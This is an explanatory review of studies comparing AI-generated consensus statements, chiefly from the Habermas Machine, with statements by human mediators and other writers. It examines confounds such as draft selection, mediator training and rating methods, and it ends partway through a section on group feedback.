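# Comparing AI-written and human-written consensus statements: confounds and how to control them

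## What has been compared, and what a preference could mean

A consensus statement is a short text meant to express what a group of people with differing opinions can jointly accept. Juries, treaty negotiators and citizens' assemblies all need such texts, which a chair, clerk or mediator usually drafts. Since about 2022, researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have been training large language models (AI systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it) to do the drafting. They then ask each group member how much they agree with the model's statement. In one large experiment, they also asked members to compare it with a human mediator's statement, and members chose the model's somewhat more often. How much one can conclude from that result depends on who the human mediators were, what the mediators and the model each had to work with, and what members were responding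 to when they preferred one statement to the other.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, printed one of their model's statements beside the three opinions it was based on. They picked the example at random from statements on questions that divided a group, in this case whether to lower the speed limit on roads. One participant thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted lower limits, arguing that fast driving pollutes, wastes fuel, wears tyres and kills people while hardly shortening journeys. The third found the limits mainly fine and approved of the reductions near schools and parks in their area. The model's statement was that the current limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be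 stricter where there are many pedestrians, and that there should be more education about the effects of driving too fast, including pollution and fuel use.

All three participants can find some of their own views in this statement. But two of them wanted at least some limits lowered, and it opens by calling the current limits appropriate. For the participant who worried about pollution, it offers an education campaign that nobody had proposed. Perhaps all three would sign it anyway, and a compromise that nobody proposed can be a good one. Still, someone who knew only that the group liked the statement could not tell whether it reported their views accurately or used agreeable prose to make their disagreements seem smaller than they were.

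A summary can be checked against its source without consulting anyone, but a consensus statement succeeds only if the people whose opinions went into it accept it. Bakker and colleagues therefore asked those same people for two ratings of each statement, both on seven-point scales. The endorsement rating covers how far the rater personally agrees with the statement, and the quality rating covers how good the statement is, regardless of the rater's own opinion. Most later studies of these systems ask for some version of both.

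### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. They modelled it on a "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately and then proposes something all of them might accept. Each member of a group, typically of five people, writes a private opinion, about 65 words long on average. The system then works in three steps.

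A generator reads the question and all the opinions and drafts sixteen different candidate statements. It is a version of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. Tessler and colleagues trained it further on statements that earlier participants had rated as high in quality, using data from 578 groups discussing 1,630 questions.

Next, a reward model predicts what each member will make of each draft. A reward model is a model trained on human ratings to predict how much a given person will like a given statement; this one is a smaller Chinchilla with 1.4 billion parameters. It takes one member's opinion and one draft and returns a score. The training data were rankings by earlier participants, which the researchers split into pairs ("this person put draft *a* above draft *b*"). They fitted the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula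 for paired contests:

$$P(a \text{ above } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores of the two drafts for that person. If the scores are equal, each draft has an even chance of being preferred. If they differ by one point, the higher-scoring draft has about a 73% chance. Sorting each member's sixteen scores gives a predicted ranking for that member.

The last step is an election in which these predicted rankings serve as the ballots. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time and counts how many members rank one above the other. If the results form a cycle, with *a* beating *b*, *b* beating *c* and *c* beating *a*, the method uses the stronger chain of victories to decide. One advantage is that near-duplicates do not split the vote. Suppose three of five members each favour a different one of three almost identical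 drafts, and the other two members favour a fourth. If only first choices counted, the fourth draft would win with two votes. In paired contests it loses three to two to each near-duplicate, and one of those wins.

The 2022 forerunner chose the draft with the highest average predicted score across the group, rather than holding an election. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) criticize averaging because it assumes that the strength of one person's preference can be weighed directly against another's, and because it may reward participants who exaggerate. They also report that the reward model and the election together contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. So choosing among drafts, as well as writing them, matters a good deal to the system's success.

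The full procedure has a further stage, in which members criticise the winning statement in writing, after which the system drafts new statements and elects a winner again. The experiment with human mediators left that stage out.

### The 2024 experiment with human mediators

The human texts in the 2022 study were participants' own opinions, not consensus statements. Group members preferred the model's best statement to the best-liked opinion 65% of the time (interval 61 to 69), but, as Bakker and colleagues noted, nobody had written those opinions with consensus in mind. The figure therefore largely measures the advantage of trying to speak for a group.

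For a fairer comparison, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator. In all, 439 people took part, a few short of 75 full groups. The human mediator baseline consists of these mediators and the conditions they wrote under. The mediators were not professionals, but they had some training and could earn a bonus. In each of four rounds, the other members wrote their opinions on a new question about British public policy, and the mediator and the Habermas Machine each produced a statement. Members saw one statement from each source, rated both for endorsement and quality, and ranked them.

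Raters preferred the machine's statement in 56% of these paired judgements and the mediator's in 44%. A writer's share of these preferences is called its win rate. With five members per group judging in each of four rounds, there were at most 1,500 judgements. They are not independent, because each person judged several pairs and a whole group judged the same pair. The researchers accounted for this with a mixed-effects model, a regression that lets such clusters differ, and estimated the probability of preferring the machine's statement at 0.575, with an interval from 0.535 to 0.614. The lead is small, but chance is a poor explanation for it because the interval excludes an even split.

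The ratings also favored the machine's statements, with odds ratios of 1.36 for endorsement and 1.54 for quality. An odds ratio of 1.36 means that, at any point on the rating scale, the odds of a rating above that point are 1.36 times as high for the machine's statement as for the human mediator's. For example, if half the ratings of human statements were "agree" or better, the share for the machine's statements would be about 58% with an odds ratio of 1.36 and about 61% with one of 1.54. The difference between the two odds ratios could easily be noise, because the underlying coefficients are 0.31 for endorsement and 0.43 for quality, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08.

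Later writers sometimes report a share of judgements as a share of participants. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, but the original figure is a share of judgements. That figure could arise if everyone slightly favoured the AI's statements, or if a minority always chose them while the rest split evenly. Someone deciding whether to use such a system would want to know which it was, because in the second case most people have no preference for the AI's statements.

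The result also comes from a model that is early by the standards of late 2026. The researchers collected their data between January and August 2023, using a system built on Chinchilla, a 2022 model. But a newer model would not necessarily do better. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their fine-tuned Chinchilla performed better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more modern Google model that they had given instructions but not fine-tuned. They expected that applying the same training to a larger model would improve the results further.

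### Tests with newer models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison by testing a newer model's group statements against statements that people wrote from the same opinions. The closest studies each lack one necessary part of this comparison.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) uses newer models and many human judges but includes no human-written summaries, so its results can rank models against each other but can't show how any of them compares with a human mediator. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 750 summaries of subsets of those opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote down their own view of a question, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that view, how informative and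 neutral it was, and how suitable it was for policy decisions. They then compared it with a second summary. The main problem the study reports is that the models' summaries tend to under-represent minority positions. It also gives a reason to distrust general-purpose language models as a cheaper substitute for human raters, since their scores never correlated with people's above 0.4.

Fact-checking research has compared human and AI writers directly. On the social network X, users write Community Notes, short corrections attached to misleading posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a successful note resembles a consensus statement. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, draft 100 notes per post by merging existing human ones, then picked the best with a simulated jury of raters, much as the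 Habermas Machine picks its winner. For 100 posts, participants compared the result with the best existing human note, without being told which was which, and chose the AI's 75.2% of the time.

That is a far larger margin than 56 to 44, but the AI and the human writers had different tasks. The AI note combined what several people had found, while each human note reflected one contributor's effort. In a follow-up, participants preferred the jury's pick to an ordinary AI summary of the same notes 61.5% of the time, so selection alone gave a noticeable advantage. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a more recent field evaluation on X itself, raters on the left, center and right all gave AI-written notes a higher share of "helpful" ratings than human-written ones.

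These results make it plausible that a current model would beat lay mediators by more than Chinchilla did, but they do not measure that margin. A fact-checking note has to be accurate and useful to readers who hold opposing views, whereas a consensus statement has to represent people who can judge whether it reflects their own opinion.

### Three claims that a win might support

People cite the 2024 result to support at least three claims: that groups prefer AI-written consensus statements, that these statements represent the group more fairly, and that AI mediates better than people. Any one could be true while the other two are false, and each needs a different comparison to test it.

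The experiment provides its most direct evidence about preference. Showing that groups prefer one kind of text requires members to judge both kinds on the same question, with both writers drawing on the same opinions, and the experiment roughly met these conditions. It is still unclear how far the preference extends beyond mediators of this sort, and what it consists of. Bakker and colleagues admitted that they did not know exactly why people preferred their model's statements. They thought the statements might be better written in general, or that people might be using quality as a stand-in for agreement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a member may also endorse a statement because it looks like the outcome of a fair process, without agreeing with all of it. The preference is real under any of these explanations, and that may be enough for someone who only wants a text that the group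 will accept.

A statement is fair if it represents the opinions it was written from, and its popularity is weak evidence that it does. Everyone may like a statement that leaves out an awkward minority position, even the minority if the prose is warm enough. A test of fairness would compare statements that a human mediator and a model wrote from the same set of opinions, using the same method to measure how much of each opinion each statement includes.

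Tessler and colleagues developed a measure of this kind. They used a program that converts text into lists of numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" on the question at hand. They then estimated how strongly the minority's opinions influenced the group statement's position on that line. In the groups that showed some disagreement, minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the machine's initial statements. After critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. This is good evidence that the machine did not ignore minorities' positions on the question, but it doesn't show whether their reasons made it into the statement. The article also gives these weights only for the machine. Concluding that the machine represents groups more fairly than people do would require the same numbers for the human mediators' statements.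 The article's one direct comparison, by outside raters, found no significant difference between the two in fair summary or in including the minority view.

The broadest claim is that AI mediates better, and it is also the easiest to make unintentionally. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on AI representatives in deliberation, describes the 2024 result carefully, saying that the machine outperforms human mediators "in preference ratings". But in their own later summary, Tessler and colleagues write of AI mediation "outperforming human mediation". People go through mediation to reach an outcome, such as a settlement or a narrower disagreement. Testing the broader claim would therefore require randomly assigning groups to an AI or a human mediator, running the process to its end in both cases, and comparing the outcomes.

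The 2024 experiment could not do this cleanly, because every group saw a statement from each source in every round. If a group's views converged afterwards, either statement might have been responsible. The article's evidence on convergence comes from other cohorts and compares AI mediation with no mediation. In groups that went through the full AI procedure, the gap between the share of members on one side of an issue and the share on the other widened by about eight percentage points on average, meaning that members moved towards a common position. The gap did not change in groups that only read each other's opinions. An exploratory analysis of the rounds in which human mediators had beaten the AI found similar convergence, and Tessler and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from caucus mediation itself, whoever writes the statements.

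More recent experiments have begun to measure outcomes, but so far none has included a human mediator. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) covers 879 people who discussed in groups of three how to divide a total of $7,200 in real money among charities. AI facilitation did not significantly improve group consensus. In the larger of its two studies, groups had either no facilitator or an AI facilitator using one of two strategies. Average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions, and the average for feeling heard was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either strategy. These results don't contradict those of the Habermas Machine, because guiding a live chat is a different job from drafting a statement out of private opinions, but they do show that a capable model can mediate without leaving a group better off. A Finnish experiment from spring 2026 is closer to the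 drafting task. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, randomly varied whether about 400 university students had AI help in integrating their viewpoints. Their abstract describes the design but gives no results.

### Confounds

A confound is a difference between the two sets of statements, other than the one under study, that could itself produce the result. Even a small confound could produce a lead as narrow as 56 to 44. Suppose that in 88 of every 100 judgements members have no real preference and choose at random, while in the other 12 they pick the longer statement, which is always the machine's. The machine would then win, on average, 44 of the random choices and all 12 of the others, for a total of 56. Nothing suggests that this is what happened.

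Whether a difference counts as a confound depends on the claim. Suppose people prefer the machine's statements because they read more smoothly. A town council choosing between the machine and a human volunteer can still count that preference in the machine's favor, because smoother writing is part of what it would be getting. But smoothness is a serious confound for a researcher who wants to know whether the machine understood the group better.

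Some rival explanations concern the writers. The people who served as mediators may have been weaker than the ones readers imagine when they hear that AI beat human mediators. The machine could also draft sixteen statements and submit the one with the best predicted reception, while the human mediators had no comparable tool for predicting the group's reactions.

Other differences are in the texts themselves. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105. They may also have been more polished, meaning better in grammar, fluency, structure and tone, as distinct from the positions and reasons they contained. They may also have hedged more, by acknowledging several sides or softening claims. Hedging is sometimes a faithful way to describe a disagreement, but sometimes people agree to a hedged statement because it commits the group to very little.

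The remaining two concern the raters. People may rate a text higher or lower just because they know or guess that a machine wrote it, so researchers try to hide authorship from them. The same person may also give different answers to "Do you agree with this?", "Is this well argued?" and "Which of these do you prefer?" about the same pair of statements. A ranking puts one statement first even when the person ranking them would sign neither.

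## Recruiting, training and paying the human writers

The conclusion we can draw from an AI's win over human writers depends partly on who those writers were. In the published comparisons, the human texts have mostly come from group members giving their own opinions, members of the public who had just learned the task, or the researchers themselves.

| Who writes the human text | What a win for the AI would support |
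|---|---|
| Group members, each stating only their own opinion | Members like a text that tries to speak for everyone more than they like another member's view |
| A randomly chosen member, asked to write for the group | The AI does better than a group that hands the task to one of its own |
| A layperson with training and a reward for doing well | The AI does better than a prepared and motivated volunteer |
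| A skilled writer, such as an editor or a committee clerk | The AI's advantage is more than better prose |
| A professional mediator | The AI writes better statements than someone the group might hire |

Professional mediators may not be the strongest human writers to compare with an AI. In its guidelines for training mediators, the Council of Europe sets out a basic curriculum and strongly recommends following it with supervision, mentoring and continuing professional development. But little of a mediator's skill may lie in drafting. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed professional mediators and found that they struggle at every stage with three things: administrative and emotional work that others do not see, charged situations in which they have to improvise, and the need to steer people by persuasion and trust because they have no formal authority. A mediator who has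 to write a hundred words from five anonymous paragraphs, without meeting anyone, can't use much of that experience, so a good newspaper editor might do better.

The right baseline also depends on what the group would do without the AI. A residents' association that could never afford a mediator needs to know whether the AI beats a volunteer, while a court service considering replacing its mediators needs to know how the AI compares with them.

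### Opinions as the human baseline

In their 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues compared model-written statements with the opinions that participants wrote themselves in groups of four. Of the participants, 189 discussed questions on topics that had come up in the model's training, and 186 discussed questions on topics that had not. The instructions asked for a personal opinion with some justification, and each person had five minutes to write 10 to 200 words in a text box that blocked pasting. The model then wrote three statements based on the group's opinions. Each participant rated these statements and the other three members' opinions, which were shown without names. Participants earned £15 an hour on average.

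Bakker and colleagues analysed the agreement ratings in two ways. When they compared each participant's average ratings of the model's three statements and the three opinions, the statements were rated higher 78% of the time (interval 75 to 80). When they compared each participant's favourite statement with their favourite opinion, the statement was rated higher 65% of the time. On the unfamiliar topics, the two figures were 76% and 59.5%.

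The first analysis makes the model look better because opinions vary more than statements do. Suppose a participant rates the other members' three opinions 7, 4 and 1 and the three statements 6, 5 and 5. The statements have the higher average, 5.3 against 4, but the participant's favorite text is still another member's opinion. In a group of four, there is a fair chance that another member agrees with the participant almost completely, and no compromise will please the participant as much as that member's opinion.

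Comparing favourites is therefore a harder test for the model. It is harder than necessary in one way, because a group has to settle on a single text, whereas in this analysis a group could have four different favourite opinions. The test is also much too easy in another way, because the people who wrote the opinions were not trying to win anyone over.

The drop from 65% to 59.5% on unfamiliar topics is limited evidence of a real difference, because the two figures come from different people, their intervals overlap (61 to 69 and 56 to 63), and the comparison of averages hardly changed. Nor does the small gap between 59.5% and the 56% from the 2024 experiment show that trained mediators write barely better than people who are just giving their opinion. The two studies used different versions of the system, and one compared ratings of favourites while in the other people ranked two texts.

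Bakker and colleagues considered using consensus statements by expert writers who had read the opinions, as training examples for the model, not as a benchmark. They point out, however, that in earlier research on summarisation, models that learned by imitation could imitate poor examples along with good ones. The experts' statements would have made a much better benchmark than individual opinions.

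### The mediators in the 2024 experiment

Tessler and colleagues trained randomly chosen human mediators to write effective group statements and promised them a bonus, which the researchers call generous, for each statement that the group preferred.

Choosing the mediators at random made them typical of the participants, most of whom came from an online crowdsourcing platform. If people had volunteered for the role, the more confident writers would probably have come forward, and nobody could have said how they compared with the rest. Random choice also spread the comparison over about 75 people, so no single gifted or careless writer could decide the result. The drawback is that the experiment measures the average participant's performance as a mediator, whereas most groups that need a chair or a secretary look for someone who is good at the job.

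Tessler and colleagues state that they trained the mediators, so accounts of the experiment that call them untrained are wrong as they stand. The article gives neither the length of the training nor the size of the bonus; the full instructions are in its supplement. The researchers' own phrase, "incentivized but nonprofessional", is the best short description of the mediators. People who write "untrained" may mean that the mediators had no background in mediation, which is very likely true of nearly all of them, given how the researchers picked them. The distinction affects how far one should discount the result. If the mediators had received no preparation, one would naturally expect a little coaching to eliminate a lead of 56 to 44. Since they had received some, it is unknown whether more or better training would do so.

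The bonus addresses a separate problem, low effort. People on a flat fee have little reason to take care over their last statement of the session, and outperforming bored writers would be weak evidence of the machine's ability. But what a bonus rewards also shapes what people write. These mediators earned more when the group preferred their statement, and the machine was also trained to win the group's approval, so the comparison is fair for a claim about preference. It is less suited to a claim about fair representation, since a mediator who wants the money may do best by pleasing most of the group and giving little attention to a lone dissenter.

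A bonus also can't give writers skill they lack. Tessler and colleagues had 155 people from outside the groups judge the statements, and these raters thought the human ones were more likely to represent the writer's own opinion. Neutrality is central to most accounts of mediation, but a beginner who cares about the question may not notice that they are favoring their own view. The AI's advantage may therefore be partly due to the human writers' inexperience.

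People tend to leave out these details when they describe the result. Tessler and colleagues write only "human mediators" in their abstract and don't use the word "nonprofessional" until much later. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) lists "consensus statements from human mediators" among the "high-quality baselines" that such a model has beaten. Someone reading that description would have no reason to think the mediators were recruited from a crowdsourcing platform.

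### Human mediators in dispute research

Studies of AI in disputes have used a wider range of human mediators. These mediators intervene in a quarrel between two parties rather than draft a joint statement, but choosing a baseline raises much the same problems.

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared messages written by OpenAI's GPT-4o with messages written by the paper's own co-authors, using 50 short, invented disputes over matters such as parcel deliveries and noisy dogs. The co-authors' knowledge of law varied, none had mediation experience, and none was a native English speaker. Evaluators, who also had no mediation experience and did not know which message was which, rated GPT-4o's message better in 60% of the disputes and at least as good in 84%.

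Before writing, the model and the person each chose which types of intervention the dispute called for, from a list of thirteen in a guide by Canada's Department of Justice. Evaluators preferred the model's choice in 22 disputes and the person's in 19, and saw no difference in the other 9. Leaving ties aside, the model won 54% of the comparisons of choices and 79% of the comparisons of messages. Better choices cannot explain its lead on the messages, because Tan and colleagues had the model write from the types of intervention that the person had chosen. One would expect this gap between choices and messages if the human writers were at a disadvantage mainly in their English, though models may simply be better at drafting than at working out what a dispute needs.

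Inexperience probably lowered the human writers' ratings too. Tan and colleagues report that their annotators often proposed very specific solutions or even indicated who was at fault, and that these messages were rated lower because mediators may not be supposed to do this. In a dispute over a picture on social media, for example, the human writer told one party that they had to delete the picture because keeping it was illegal. A short lesson on the mediator's role might have prevented many of these messages. The researchers acknowledge that their study can't show how trained mediators would have handled the disputes.

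*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) recruited 50 novice mediators through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The dispute was between the buyer and the seller of a basketball jersey, with an AI always playing the buyer and a person playing the seller. The mediator was either a novice or an AI built on two versions of GPT-5, and some disputes had no mediator. Everyone received $3.50. If the parties reached an agreement, a novice mediator earned a further $1.50 to $3.00, depending on how much of the possible joint gain the agreement captured. Because this bonus rewards a good outcome and not just a popular message, it is a better incentive for testing whether someone can mediate.

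Novices read a short page of instructions, and Hale and Gratch put the same text into the AI's prompt, but this did not prepare the two equally. The page's reasons to step in included hostile language and deadlock, but not the chance to suggest a trade, in which each party gives up something it cares less about. The AI still suggested trades at 38% of the points where it could have stepped in, compared with 7% for the novices. For example, the AI would suggest a partial refund in return for updated reviews, while a novice might just remind both parties that they would have to compromise. The AI had presumably picked up a good deal of negotiation advice from its training text, whereas the novices had only the page and what they already knew.

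The disputes without a mediator make it possible to judge the human baseline. Disputes broke down 47% of the time with the AI, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a novice. These differences could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that either the AI or the novices helped people reach agreement. Beating the novices would be a modest achievement, since they may be no better than having no mediator. A study of consensus statements could include a similar check by also showing members the best-liked individual opinion. If the human mediators' statements did no better than that opinion, it would be hard to treat them as a serious benchmark.

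Hale and Gratch write that any use in high-stakes professional settings would first need a test against trained mediators. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) compare an AI mediator with human mediators they describe as professional. Thirty-eight students prepared for a simulated dispute between roommates by talking with a mediator for eight to ten minutes, 20 with the AI and 18 with a human. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human, which Bergen and Kraus call broadly comparable. With so few students, the study could have missed a considerable difference.

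The human mediators may have achieved something that the questions about trust did not measure. After talking to them, students rated the disputed issues as less important than before, by 0.36 points on average. After talking to the AI, they rated them 0.20 points more important. Bergen and Kraus interpret the first change as a sign of flexibility and the second as a sign that people were hardening their positions.

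This is hard to interpret because Bergen and Kraus do not report how many mediators there were, their qualifications, how they were recruited or what they earned. One mediator could have held all eighteen conversations, or each conversation could have had a different mediator. If there was only one, the study compares an AI with that particular person.

Across the three studies, the AI's advantage seems to shrink as the human mediators become more skilled. It is large against inexperienced co-authors, inconsistent against paid novices and mostly absent against professionals. But the studies also used different tasks, models and measures, which may explain the pattern. To test whether skill is the cause, researchers would have to vary the mediators' skill within one experiment.

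### How far better mediators could change the result

A rough calculation shows how much could depend on skill in the 2024 experiment. It is easiest on the log-odds scale, which takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. For a win rate of 56% this gives

$$\ln\frac{0.56}{0.44}\approx 0.24$$

Differences in skill add and subtract on this scale, as they do in the Bradley–Terry formula that the machine's reward model uses. Suppose that skill varies among the mediators along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. This number is invented. It would mean that a mediator one standard deviation above the mean beats an average mediator in about 62% of judgements. The top quarter of a bell curve lies on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, which here is about 0.64. Against those mediators, the machine's log-odds would be 0.24 − 0.64 = −0.40, and its win rate would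 be

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{0.40}}\approx 0.40$$

The same machine that beats the mediators as a whole by 56 to 44 would then lose to the best quarter of them by 60 to 40. (The calculation treats 56% as the win rate against a mediator of average skill. Averaging over all the mediators properly changes the answer by less than one percentage point.)

The conclusion depends on the invented spread, but even a small spread would erase the lead. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the machine would still win 53% of judgements against the top quarter, and with 0.19 it would win half. At 0.19, a mediator one standard deviation above the mean would beat an average one only about 55% of the time, and a larger difference between people would not be surprising. Hale and Gratch mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which novice mediators whose behaviour was closer to a language model's suggestions got better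 outcomes than the others. In their article, Tessler and colleagues report how the mediators did on average but not how widely they varied.

On the same scale, professionals would have to beat the 2024 mediators in 56% of judgements to tie with the machine.

Picking out the mediators who did best in the existing data would exaggerate how good they were, because each wrote only a few statements. If a mediator wrote three statements and five members judged each one, there would be only fifteen judgements. Luck alone would then spread the win rates of equally skilled mediators with a standard deviation of about thirteen percentage points, so the best performers would include many who had been lucky.

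A fairer method is to choose writers by how well they do on one set of questions and then compare them with the machine on new ones. Luck would still affect who is chosen. With the invented spread of 0.5, the top quarter after a trial of three statements would truly average about 0.44 above the mean, compared with 0.64 if selection were perfect, and the machine would win about 45% of judgements against them. These figures assume that the trial's fifteen judgements are independent, so they overstate its reliability. A longer trial would identify the good writers more accurately and also give the writers practice.

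### What to report about the writers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what to report about human baselines, and the list suits consensus statements well. Researchers should state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They should also give performance statistics, describe the participants' working conditions and resources, and note any differences between the human test and the AI's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible and offer another point of reference.

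By these standards, the 2024 article does well on numbers and recruitment. It also notes that the human mediators' statements, unlike the AI's, did not go through a round of critiques. It gives less detail about qualifications, since "trained" could mean anything from a page of tips to a day's course. Bergen and Kraus describe how they recruited the students in their experiment, but not the mediators on whom the comparison depends.

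A paper can report the human writers' background, qualifications and pay in a few sentences. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) does this for its legal experts, who came from prominent law schools, had all passed the national legal qualification examination and earned $8.25 an hour on average, well above the local minimum wage. Those experts evaluated and annotated the system's output and did not mediate, but the same facts would be just as useful about mediators.

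A paper comparing consensus statements should also report what the training contained, whether the writers practised and received comments, and the exact rule for the bonus, since that rule determines what the writers were trying to do. It helps to report whether they were writing in their first language and whether they held strong views on the questions. The results should include how much the writers differed from one another, because some may regularly beat the machine even if the average writer does not. The abstract should say "trained lay mediators" rather than "human mediators" if that describes the writers.

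All of this fits into a paragraph. Here is an invented example:

Sixty people, drawn at random from the online panel that also supplied the raters, wrote the human statements. None had worked as a mediator, four wrote for a living, and all were native speakers of English. Each completed a 40-minute tutorial, wrote two practice statements and received comments on both. They earned £12 an hour, plus £2 whenever at least three of the five members preferred their statement to the AI's. The AI won 56% of judgements overall, but 47% against the fifteen writers who had done best in a separate trial.

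## Giving both writers the same attempts, time and feedback

A good writer can lose to a worse one who gets more attempts. In the 2024 experiment, each human mediator wrote one statement per question, while the Habermas Machine generated sixteen drafts and submitted the one it predicted the group would prefer.

The mediators had more time than the machine, several minutes rather than seconds. But the machine had far more information about what such groups like, because Tessler and colleagues had trained it on data from 2,473 earlier participants, who were also UK residents discussing public policy. The mediators had some training and whatever they already knew about their fellow citizens. The experiment had no critique phase for either writer, so groups compared two first versions.

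Comparing one human attempt with sixteen AI attempts slightly overstates the difference, because people also try out and discard sentences as they write, though without a reward model to guide them.

### What sixteen drafts are worth

Best-of-N selection means generating N drafts and submitting only the one predicted to do best. If the group's approval of a statement is a single number that follows a bell curve across drafts, the best of four random drafts will score, on average, about 1.03 standard deviations higher than a single random draft, and the best of sixteen about 1.77 higher.

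Nobody knows the real approval before the group votes, so the system has to choose by prediction, and some of the drafts that look best will owe their high scores to the reward model's errors. If predictions and real approval have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected gain in real approval is

$$\text{gain} = \rho \times m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the average height of the best of N drafts, in standard deviations. The last column of this table uses an invented correlation of 0.4. A reward model that good would pick the better of two random drafts about 63% of the time.

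| Number of drafts | Gain if predictions were perfect | Gain if they correlate 0.4 with approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 |

The first few extra drafts matter most. The first three add 0.41 standard deviations, and the next twelve add only 0.29. Even a thousand drafts would gain less than twice as much as sixteen.

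How far this moves the win rate depends on how much the drafts differ. On the log-odds scale, a win rate of 56% is a lead of about 0.24. A gain of 0.71 standard deviations would produce that whole lead if a draft one standard deviation above average beat an average draft in about 58% of judgements. Two summaries of the same five opinions could easily differ by that much. If the drafts were nearly identical, sixteen would be hardly better than one. In the 2022 forerunner, Bakker and colleagues shuffled the order of the opinions before each draft, partly to get more variety.

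### How much selection helped in practice

The 2022 study by Bakker and colleagues tested selection directly by comparing two versions of their system. The full version picked the one of sixteen drafts with the highest predicted average approval, while the other used the same fine-tuned model to submit a single draft. Group members endorsed the selected statements more strongly, with an odds ratio of about 1.13 (log-odds regression coefficient 0.12, standard error 0.047, p = 0.011). On topics that had not come up in training, the odds ratio was about 1.30 (coefficient 0.26, standard error 0.071).

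Choosing among drafts made a clearer difference to unanimity. On questions that had divided the group, every member at least somewhat agreed with the full system's statement in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% for the single-draft version. Two versions of the model that the researchers had prompted but not fine-tuned reached 31.6% and 33.8%. Fine-tuning alone therefore had no detectable effect on unanimity, which improved only when the system could choose among drafts.

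One of the study's printed examples shows how choosing among drafts can raise approval. Four people gave their opinions on whether to ban smoking in the home. The single-draft version proposed a ban where children are present, and their responses were "neutral", "agree", "disagree" and "neutral". The selected statement said that smoking should be banned in public places but not in the home. Two members strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and one somewhat disagreed, which raised the average from 4 to 5.5 on the seven-point scale. Three of the four had opposed a ban in the home, but two of those three had also said that children needed protecting. The selected statement reflected the majority's opposition to a home ban but omitted the concern about children. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it shows that selecting for approval doesn't necessarily produce a fuller account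 of what people said.

The 2022 figures give only a rough idea of how much of the machine's 2024 lead would remain without selection, because the system, its training data and its method of choosing had all changed in between. In 2024, its advantage in endorsement over human mediators was 0.31 on the same kind of scale. Subtracting the lower 2022 figure, 0.12, leaves 0.19, which would still be a real lead. Subtracting the higher one, 0.26, leaves 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero given the uncertainty in both numbers. These results suggest that selection could account for anything from a modest part of the lead to nearly all of it.

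The 2024 system seems to have depended more on selection than the 2022 system did. When Tessler and colleagues removed one component at a time, they found that the reward model and election contributed most to endorsement. In 2022, fine-tuning had added more to average endorsement than selection did. The fine-tuned model's single drafts beat those of the same model prompted with three examples by a coefficient of 0.40, or 0.35 on new topics. Selection may have mattered more in 2024 because the election worked better than averaging, or because the newer reward model predicted people's reactions more accurately.

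However, both advantages come from earlier participants' ratings. Tessler and colleagues say that training on such data is also the main reason their small reward model outperformed a much larger general-purpose language model. Anyone equalising conditions would therefore have to consider access to ratings as well as the number of drafts. Human writers could study a few dozen statements with the ratings they received, or practise on earlier groups' opinions and see how the reward model scored their statements.

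Selection also helps most when the choice and the final judgement use the same standard. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) scored each statement by how improbable it was under a language model prompted with each member's opinion, and counted only the worst-served member's score, so lower was better. Choosing the best of four drafts by that same score gave an average of 6.35. A prompted version of the Habermas Machine also had four candidates, plus a round of critiques, but it chose by simulated election and averaged 9.67. No people rated these statements, and a method that selects on the scoring measure has an advantage on it. The 2024 Habermas Machine had a similar advantage, because its reward model had learned from participants' rankings and the groups then judged by ranking.

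### Feedback from the group

Tessler and colleagues tested the critique stage of the full procedure with three sets of participants, 1,692 people in all. At the end of each round, participants chose between the first winning statement and the revised one. The three sets chose the revision 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

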